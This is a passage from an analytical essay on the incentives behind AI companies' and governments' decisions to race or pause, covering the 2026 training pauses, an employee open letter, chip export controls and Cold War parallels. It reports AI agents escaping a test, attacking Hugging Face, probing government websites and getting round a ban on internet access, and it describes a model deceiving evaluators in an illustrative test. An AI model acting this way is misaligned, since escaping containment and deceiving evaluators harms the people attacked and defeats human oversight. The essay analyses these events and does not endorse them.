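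Anthropic's condition, that it holds back only while in the lead, fits another part of Tan's theory. A leader can wait until its own system is safe, even if it would otherwise race, when it can verify that its rivals won't be able to deploy for a long time. Tan adds that the same monitoring can backfire near the end of the race, because a company that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Anthropic's condition also protects nobody when two companies are level, since neither is leading.

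These clauses are fairly believable as descriptions of how the companies expect to behave. Critics were bound to notice them, so a company that only wanted to look responsible would have left them out. Still, a policy is weaker evidence than an action, and a company can use its rivals as an excuse.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), this surprised the company's officials. Over the next five months OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of its work twice.

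| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July, one of them in a British government test |
| From late September | OpenAI | Training and use of its most capable models | About four weeks | Another escape, on 20 September |
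| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence in this group that information matters, because each step the company took followed from something it had found out. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had announced stronger controls on 18 August. A month later, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI learned from this that its repairs had failed, and it stopped training again within a week. It then used its strongest models to search for other ways out, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security,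 no internet access* reports that training restarted on 23 October.

But the pressure on OpenAI had also grown. The company had disclosed dozens more incidents since July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September halt came only hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on federal websites. The company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Stopping to repair a known fault is easier than slowing down in general, because a company that keeps leaking agents onto the internet will be sued or regulated whatever its rivals do.

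### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that it had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and Willison gives 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Fortune (2026) also lists Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment as signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

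The signers think AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and see a real risk that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They describe every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not call for a slowdown itself.

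The people who know most about these systems were therefore describing a constraint created by incentives and asking for ways to loosen it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone, so survival depended on coordination. If the signers are right, they would learn little from a better forecast of the danger, but a way to check that rivals had slowed down could be decisive.

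Mowshowitz reproduces a count of signatures by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may never have seen the statement or do work that has little to do with AI research. Signing was also fairly safe, because the employers approved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of a staff revolt than one might assume from the number of signatures, and signing it is weaker evidence of conviction than resigning and giving up shares.

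It did give the companies some common knowledge. A researcher at OpenAI who privately wanted the option of a slowdown could now see that hundreds of colleagues and competitors wanted it too, and knew that they could see the same. Mowshowitz became more hopeful partly because he had not expected so much support. This common knowledge could help in a stag hunt, but each company still needs to know what the others are doing, which a signature does not show.

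Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, complained that the signers had been too gentle. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Mowshowitz accepts much of this but thinks the wording had to be vague to get so many important people to sign. So the letter doesn't say how great its signers think the danger is, or when they would want their own company to stop.

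### Whether the pauses refute Tan

Tan predicted that "warning shots", disasters that stop short of ending humanity, would not deter the race to AGI, because the winner would still take everything. The current draft of his paper dates from May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, which at first sight refutes his prediction.

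But Tan's prediction assumes a catastrophe that harms the leader and the follower equally. The July attack harmed OpenAI much more than its rivals. OpenAI had to investigate the attack, explain it to governments, repair its systems and admit that its agents had leaked some users' private images. In Tan's model, a cost that falls only on the company responsible does not cancel out, and he expects such costs to work best against severe but survivable accidents. The summer pauses are therefore what his theory would predict for companies trying to avoid another damaging accident.

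Amodei thinks every leading company should behave as if the attack had happened to it. But in early September, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted Anthropic as only the second leading company to disclose a pause, and both companies had had incidents of their own. This fits the view that news of the danger was not enough by itself to make companies pause, since companies without incidents should otherwise have paused too. Those companies may have paused without disclosing it, or had less to fix.

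Anthropic's November delay is harder for Tan to explain because no incident prompted it. After both companies disclosed their summer pauses, a popular AI commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses and asked the companies to act before losing control of anything next time. Anthropic then did so. But Anthropic used part of the delay to protect the model's weights, which even a company that cared only about winning would want to do, because stolen weights could help a competitor catch up. The time spent on alignment is better evidence against Tan, though unreliable models are also bad for business.

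To refute him, a company would have to hold back a system it expected to win the race with, while believing a rival would soon deploy its own. No company came close to doing this in 2026. The pauses do show that a warning shot can change what companies do for several weeks, which matters if they use the time well.

### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap between American companies. It is also between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

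The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland reports a median delay of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Two and a half days is about 3% of a three-month gap.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks later than planned while the research that leads to dangerous AI hardly slows down. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is nearly $8 billion, so if the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, the delay would still cost Anthropic about $800 million.

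Suppose each day of lost progress reduces a company's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. In the running example, a delay that set the company back 42 days would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from the company's AI from 10% to about 8.3%. If it set the company back 2.5 days, a cut to 9.9% would be enough. Even a leader who expected very little benefit from the extra time might agree to that, so an outsider can infer much less about Anthropic's willingness to lose the race than the delay's six-week length would suggest.

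The same essay makes a less dramatic announcement that could matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The rule is an experiment that Anthropic may abandon. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days for every leading company. The same group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for all leading companies, as one would expect if competition limits what Anthropic will do alone.

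### Other reasons to pause

Several other pressures could have produced the same pauses, and the dates help to separate some of them.

When both companies disclosed their summer pauses, they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Investors might have disliked the delay but would have disliked another attack more. If Anthropic had been cautious only to make the sale go smoothly, it should have become less cautious afterwards. But Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the November delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. This suggests that the share sale was not the whole explanation, but the evidence is not decisive. Anthropic may have made the decision before the sale, and a listed company still needs to reassure its shareholders.

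Regulation is harder to rule out. Lotz writes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A commenter on StanislavKrym noticed that the six weeks would end around when the new Congress took its seats, and worried that the delay was a "fake out". A company that expects a law may slow down early to influence what the law requires, or to show that it doesn't need one. If that happened here, the incentive constraint would have already begun to loosen, because the prospect of a law changes a company's rewards before any law exists.

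Public anger and staff pressure rose in the same weeks as the evidence of danger, so one cannot tell from the summer pauses which of them mattered. According to Nolan, Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. That was three months before the incidents and the letter, so the move needs another explanation. Anthropic may have been responding to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model it had revealed that month but not released.

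Rivals' behaviour changed as well. Another commenter responding to StanislavKrym thought that OpenAI's safety problems had cost it about as much time in the autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. The commenter also thought that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than it would have in the spring. It may have been matching a competitor, as a company in a stag hunt should, though OpenAI had restarted training before Anthropic's delay began.

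### Who gains from restraint

Some critics think the companies call for restraint because it serves them. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic. Under them, the government would require competitors to adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Karpf writes that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has invited to work in its offices. He points out that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them, while these evaluators would depend on the company's goodwill. He adds that if they earned far less than the staff beside them, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

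A general slowdown can also help the leading company keep its lead. That could explain the high share of signatures from Anthropic, which was ahead at the time. But Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, so sincere concern could explain it equally well.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has a record of acting on its principles even when doing so hurt the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation and published risks even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend the rules in its own favour. In his November essay he adds that it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. He also thinks a careful company improves its competitors. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned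 down, which he says then take more interest in the practice. This changes rivals' incentives rather than their knowledge. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field, the same difficulty OpenAI's founders faced in 2015.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has accepted short-term sacrifices on some occasions and not on others. Two of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Both policies would probably raise Anthropic's costs, but they would raise its competitors' costs too, so his positions don't show what Anthropic would give up if its competitors didn't have to do the same.

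Amodei attributes his change of mind to new information. He writes that he saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He was persuaded in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

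Amodei proposed that Anthropic admit outside evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies. But limits on the rate of progress would need an agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government support, followed by an attempt at an agreement with China. New evidence seems to have changed what Amodei wants, but competition still limits how much of that Anthropic will do by itself. Six weeks is far shorter than the year or two he thinks would make a real difference.

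In January Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin. If it waits longer while a competitor pulls ahead with a new model, it will be much harder to argue that Anthropic holds back only when it has little to lose by waiting.

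## Testing the explanations on government decisions

Like companies, governments have rivals, and a president can lose an election much as a chief executive can lose a job. Most of the documents behind today's AI policies are still secret, but the United States has declassified much of what its leaders read before two major decisions in the 1960s. Historians can therefore compare what those leaders knew with what they did.

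### The missile gap

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, eight months into his presidency, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the months ahead. The government believed the new figure. On 21 October the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

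Yet the planned number of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, kept rising. Eisenhower's last budget had allowed for about 540. Kennedy raised the total to 600 in March 1961, and to 800 in the budget he sent to Congress in January 1962, four months after the new estimate. The force levelled off at 1,000 in 1967.

Desmond Ball's history of these decisions, *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), explains the number as a political compromise. The Air Force wanted as many as 3,000 Minutemen, and the general in charge of its bombers and missiles spoke of 10,000. The Navy wanted money for Polaris, its submarine-launched missile. Congress wanted more weapons than the president did. In 1961 it voted about $500 million for extra bombers that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had not requested and refused to buy. Some of Kennedy's staff thought a few hundred Minutemen would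 be enough. But Kennedy could hardly admit that the missile gap he had campaigned on did not exist and then build fewer missiles than Eisenhower had planned.

In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), David Halberstam writes that White House advisers told Kennedy 450 missiles would do as much good as the 950 McNamara was requesting, and that McNamara agreed. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he still wanted 950, McNamara said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". If the story is accurate, a better count of Soviet missiles would not have lowered his request, because he already thought it was too high.

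McNamara later gave a different explanation. In a speech in September 1967, he said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. Missiles take years to build, so in 1961 he had to prepare for the force the Soviet Union might have in 1965, which no photograph could show. This is a fair point, and it fits the earlier distinction between knowing a rival's capability and knowing its intentions. But Kennedy's advisers faced the same uncertainty and still thought several hundred fewer missiles would be enough. McNamara also had a reason to prefer this account, because buying missiles to please Congress would be more embarrassing than lacking information about Soviet plans.

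The new estimate did give McNamara an argument against 3,000 missiles, and without it he might have had to accept many more than 1,000.

### Vietnam and the odds of winning

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House, blamed the Vietnam War on "the politics of inadvertence". In *The Bitter Heritage* (1967) he described a series of small steps that each seemed likely to be enough but led only to the next. If he was right, an honest estimate at any step could have stopped the war from growing.

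Daniel Ellsberg had worked on the Pentagon's secret history of the war, which he leaked in 1971. His essay *The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine*, published that year, compared what advisers had told each president with what the president then did. In November 1961, for example, McNamara warned Kennedy that the chances were "probably sharply against" saving South Vietnam without a substantial American force, which might have to reach 205,000 men. Kennedy sent advisers and helicopters instead. Ellsberg concluded that presidents had usually known their measures were too small to win, and that their rule was simply not to lose Vietnam before the next election.

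Leslie Gelb, who had directed the secret history, and Richard Betts reached a similar conclusion in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). They argue that presidents and most of their senior advisers escalated because they thought it vital not to lose, not because optimistic reports had deluded them. At each stage, these leaders did roughly the minimum needed to avoid losing. The book is subtitled *The System Worked* because, in Gelb and Betts's view, the government gave its leaders realistic estimates and then carried out the policy they chose.

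Records of Lyndon Johnson's decision to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam support this account. In March 1965 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's aides, wrote that avoiding a humiliating defeat made up 70% of the American aim, and a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese only 10%. On 22 July the head of the Marine Corps told Johnson that the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. Six days later Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 to 125,000 troops. He had told his national security adviser by telephone in May 1964 that Vietnam was not worth fighting for but that he saw no way out. A recording of that call became public in the 1990s, long after both books on the war had appeared.

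A small calculation shows why knowing the odds might not have stopped him. Suppose a president thinks that losing before the next election would cost him 10 and that sending more troops would cost him 4. Without the troops he is sure to lose. He should send them if they have more than a 40% chance of holding off defeat until the election, even if they have almost no chance of winning the war. Correcting his estimate of that chance from 90% to 60% would change nothing. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

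This account fits some years better than others. Reports from Vietnam in 1962 and 1963 were far too optimistic, and in October 1963 the White House announced that most of the American military task could be finished by the end of 1965. Better information might have mattered then. It would certainly have mattered in August 1964, when Congress gave Johnson authority to use force after hearing of two attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Congress was therefore constrained by poor information at a time when the president may not have been.

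Johnson may also have been wrong about the consequences of losing, which matter as much as the odds in the calculation. The CIA told him in June 1964 that if South Vietnam and Laos fell, probably no other country in the region would quickly follow, except perhaps Cambodia. In September 1967 the agency's director sent him a paper arguing that the risks of an unfavourable outcome were more limited than most people had assumed. Neither assessment seems to have changed what he did, and McNamara later wrote that Johnson never showed him the second. Johnson told his biographer Doris Kearns that he had expected the loss of Vietnam to wreck his presidency, as the "loss" of China to communism had damaged Truman's. No analysis of South-East Asia could have reassured him about that.

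### Who decides where the chips go

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of these chips to China. The Commerce Department writes the rules, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy help decide on licences. Congress can overrule all four departments by passing a law, and the president can do so with an announcement.

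| When | What changed | What had happened before | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on the most powerful chips | Officials had decided to seek the largest possible lead in key technologies | A change of aim |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to two weaker chips, the A800 and H800 | Nvidia had designed both to fall just under the first limits | New facts |
| April 2025 | Licence required for a weaker chip still, the H20 | The Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched American models | New facts, though a trade war had just begun |
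| May 2025 | Trump withdrew a Biden rule capping sales to most countries | Nvidia had campaigned against it, and Trump was arranging deals in the Gulf | Lobbying and a new president |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, and China had restricted rare-earth exports | Lobbying and trade talks |
| November 2025 | A rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies suspended for a year | Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce | Trade talks |
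| December 2025 | Sales of the much stronger H200 allowed, with 25% of the revenue going to the government | More lobbying by Nvidia, and progress at its Chinese competitor Huawei | Mainly lobbying |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Officials had known about this loophole for years | Unclear |

The causes in the last column are judgements, and some are firmer than others. The change of October 2023 is the clearest response to evidence, because officials could see that the first limits had failed and redrew them with the same aim. The reversal of July 2025 is the clearest case of bargaining. Nobody had found in the preceding three months that the H20 chip was harmless, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the government had made the chip part of a trade deal over rare-earth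 magnets.

The H200 decision is harder to classify. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Trump had considered discussing an even better chip with Xi, but that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative Jamieson Greer had talked him out of it. A month later he approved the H200. Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. This factual claim may be right. Trump's July 2025 order making exports of American AI official policy, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, rests on similar reasoning. A lobbyist can bring a leader real information along with pressure. But the government's share of the revenue suggests that Nvidia's argument was not the only reason for the approval, because taking a share doesn't change how much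 the sales help a rival catch up.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to GPUs counts against a purely commercial explanation, because a government willing to trade away any control for a calmer summit would have delayed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the things that could upset relations after the meeting.

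But ignorance can't explain why the rule took so long. The Commerce Department had asked for advice on the rental of computing power to Chinese customers in October 2023, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill on it in January 2026. For three years, officials would have learned little from a better report on the loophole. To find out why they finally acted, an analyst would need the record of who objected and when they stopped.

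### What Claude Mythos changed

In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan for AI that put growth first. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* summarises it as a plan to remove regulations and build infrastructure that also calls for evaluating AI and assessing its risks to national security. The administration had little desire to decide which models companies could release.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that the disclosure pushed the administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

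This is the best evidence from 2026 that information can change what a government does about AI. The officials and their views on regulation were the same as in March, and China was still competing. Only the officials' knowledge of what a model could do had changed. The evidence was also unusually easy to act on. People could see the danger of a program that can break into government computers without a theory of misalignment, and engineers could confirm each flaw by testing it.

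But the new role did not require the administration to give up the AI race. Controlling who can use a hacking model also keeps it away from China, and the company that built it can go on training the next one. Officials would have had more to lose if responding to the same evidence had required slowing development. The disclosure also changed officials' incentives at the same time as their information, because once the public knew about Mythos, an official who had ignored it would have had to answer for any attack that followed.

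### "Nothing else matters"

By September the government had much more evidence. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for help making a slowdown possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said the United States could not pause because China would not. According to Axios, he added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

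If China is certain to race, as the rival is in Tan's model, a forecast of the danger can't change the American choice, so Bessent didn't need to dispute that AI was dangerous. But whether China would pause is a question of fact, and no American official could have known the answer in September 2026, because it depended partly on what the United States offered. If Bessent meant what he said, evidence that China would pause could change his mind.

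His second remark makes that less certain, because it does not show what he would do if China stopped. He could stop too if he only feared losing, but if he also wanted to dominate the technology, he would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that China had stopped would tempt him to pull further ahead.

The government also did not act as if staying ahead of China were all that mattered. It had allowed chip sales to China in return for rare earths and a share of the revenue. Perhaps officials believed Nvidia's argument that such sales would help the United States stay ahead. If they didn't, they were willing to give up some of the lead for money or trade but not for safety, and the race would be a weaker excuse than Bessent's words imply.

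### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sent their chief executives, and OpenAI its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the text recommends for companies with the most capable models:

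1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others.

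The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements.

Officials described the Accord in grander terms. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

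The summer's evidence clearly influenced the Accord's content. Under the Accord, companies should make sure their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, which models at three of the signatories had done. The outside audits could also help with an information constraint, since an independent auditor may tell a board what its staff were afraid to report.

The Accord does much less about incentives. A company that skips an audit to save time faces no new penalty, and Basu mentions nothing in it that would slow companies down. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the warnings had already reached people with the power to act on them. A third or fourth layer of reports would have helped only if a board member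 had read them and been willing to overrule the executives.

The meetings on standards may be useful because six competitors who describe their safeguards to one another every few months will know more about how careful their rivals are. In a stag hunt, that could give each company some assurance that the others will cooperate, although companies can exaggerate in meetings just as they can in press releases.

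### What the United States and China wrote down

Xi visited Washington in the last full week of September, and the two governments published almost the same text on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, one from the White House's fact sheet on the visit and one from the Chinese State Council. The governments agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

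The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in every military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". But Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

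| Subject | Form of the commitment |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written by both governments |
| Crisis communication between the two militaries | A promise to sign a memorandum, in China's statement |
| Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's spoken account |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press reports of the Shenzhen meeting, without details |

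In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but officials have no text they could use to hold either country to it.

The incident channel is the most concrete result. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation for an attack that nobody had ordered. The channel would provide missing information without requiring either country to give up any of its lead, which may be why they agreed on it so quickly. Bessent, who had ruled out a pause earlier in the month, worked on the channel in the talks before the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough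 to report, or what each side would tell the other. Each country may be reluctant to report an incident that reveals how capable its models are.

The two governments left more demanding commitments out of the texts. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months and left technology restrictions to later negotiations, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. The published terms don't limit training or give either country a way to check what the other is building, so they give Bessent no better evidence than he had in September about whether China would pause.

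### What Xi's concern shows

Chinese leaders have heard of the risk of losing control of AI. Xi said in both Washington and Shenzhen that AI should stay under human control, and Chinese officials had been saying so for some time. A safety framework that a government-backed committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025 lists loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI.

It is much harder to tell what they would do about it. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a joint slowdown could help it catch up, and a leader who cared only about catching up would also call for cooperation on safety. "Human control" may partly mean the Communist Party's control over what AI says. Xi gives up nothing by making the statement, especially while an American president rejects global rules and takes the blame for the lack of them.

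Suppose an American analyst sees a 50% chance that Xi would accept a real limit on Chinese AI. She thinks a leader willing to accept one has a 90% chance of making statements like his, and an unwilling leader has a 70% chance. Hearing those statements should raise her estimate only to 56%. Now suppose China offered to let inspectors into its largest data centres. If she thinks a willing leader has a 60% chance of making that offer and an unwilling one 10%, the offer alone should raise her estimate from 50% to 86%. (These numbers are also only illustrations.) Fearon's point about private information applies here. When a state has a motive to misrepresent its intentions, others should believe it only if it does something an insincere state would be reluctant to do.

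A Chinese analyst would have the same trouble with the United States. She would see a voluntary accord, a Treasury secretary who says a pause is impossible, and a new chip rule issued on the day of a friendly summit. She might well conclude that the Americans will not pause either.

### Where the evidence moved policy

American officials responded to evidence when doing so did not weaken the country's position in the AI race. They revised the chip limits in 2023 after Nvidia designed chips to get around them, began overseeing releases after Mythos, told companies to stop their models from hacking, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Evidence did not lead them to limit how fast companies train new models or to make the safety measures compulsory. The overall strictness of the chip controls rose and fell as much with lobbying and trade talks as with what officials learned about AI.

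This looks like an incentive constraint, but Trump may not believe the danger is real. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If he means it, he differs from the company heads Russell describes, who know the danger and race anyway. Bessent's argument would then explain the policy to the public without being Trump's own reason for it, and Trump's beliefs would matter more than China's actions.

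Better evidence could change that belief, but the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from the companies' own scientists did not visibly do so. Trump has also told voters that American dominance in AI is one of his achievements, which gives him a reason to discount bad news. Kennedy had a similar difficulty with the missile gap, but he accepted the new count.

The next steps in the dialogue with China could help distinguish between these explanations. If Beijing offered a limit that American inspectors could verify and Washington began serious negotiations, Bessent's stated reason would look sincere. If Washington rejected the offer without examining it, either the president does not believe the danger is real or the government wants to win more than it fears losing.

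## Choosing a remedy and checking whether it worked

Evidence that AI is dangerous might persuade a president who does not believe it is, but it would do little to change the mind of a government that wants to win even if China stops.

The table matches each diagnosis to a remedy, using the company head's training run as the example. If someone else can overrule her, an analyst should diagnose that person too.

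| What the analyst finds | What could change the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| She lacks facts or foresight | Forecasts, scenario planning and briefings | An estimate of how much two months of testing would reduce the risk |
| She holds a motivated belief | Advice she does not control, and tests agreed in advance | An outside evaluator runs the tests, and failure delays the run automatically |
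| She would stop if her rivals did | Assurance, through verification, conditional commitments and common knowledge | Inspectors tell both companies on the same day that neither has started |
| She gains by racing whatever her rivals do | Changed payoffs, through liability, shared prizes or law | The company loses a large deposit if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate |

### Forecasts and briefings

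Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on strategic awareness, describes two tools for a leader who lacks foresight. One would turn a question in ordinary language into several precise versions and estimate a probability for each. The other would simulate a decision hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the people involved and another as referee, and report which choices mattered most. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, combines the same two methods by joining scenario planning to forecasts from a crowd.

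Forecasts are easier to check than scenarios, because a forecaster builds up a record as events happen, whereas nobody can tell until 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 was informative. But Forethought admits that past cases help least with some of the most important questions, and the chance that a new kind of AI causes a catastrophe is surely one of them. The company head would do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether two more months of testing would uncover a serious fault that the present tests miss. Forecasters could practise on earlier models, and she could see how often they were right.

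Sometimes the company already has the missing information. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), on decision support, proposes a "deep briefing" tool that would search a user's emails and documents and set out the options, the people affected and the main uncertainties. Such a tool could have found the failed tests in the earlier example, which the engineer assumed somebody had reported, but it could not have found anything that staff were afraid to write down.

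### Advice the leader does not control

The same set of proposals includes an AI coach that asks its user probing questions, and a "guardian angel" that interrupts people who are about to do something they may regret. Both seem suited to countering motivated belief, but the user decides whether to switch them on. Forethought concedes that the people who would gain most from the coach, such as decision-makers in governments and AI companies, may be the least likely to adopt it. The guardian angel's optional feature of reporting a problem to a trusted outsider could help get around this. A board could make that feature compulsory for its chief executive.

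Tests agreed in advance need less technology. Suppose the company head and her board agree that an outside evaluator will run 50 trials, and that the training run will wait two months if the company's current model deceives the evaluator in more than two of them. This rule has an 89% chance of causing a delay if the model deceives in 10% of trials on average, and an 8% chance if it deceives in 2%. Without the rule, the company head would decide how many deceptions were too many after seeing the results. With the rule in place, she could still ask the board to drop it, but she would have to do so openly and explain why.

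### Assurance for leaders who would stop

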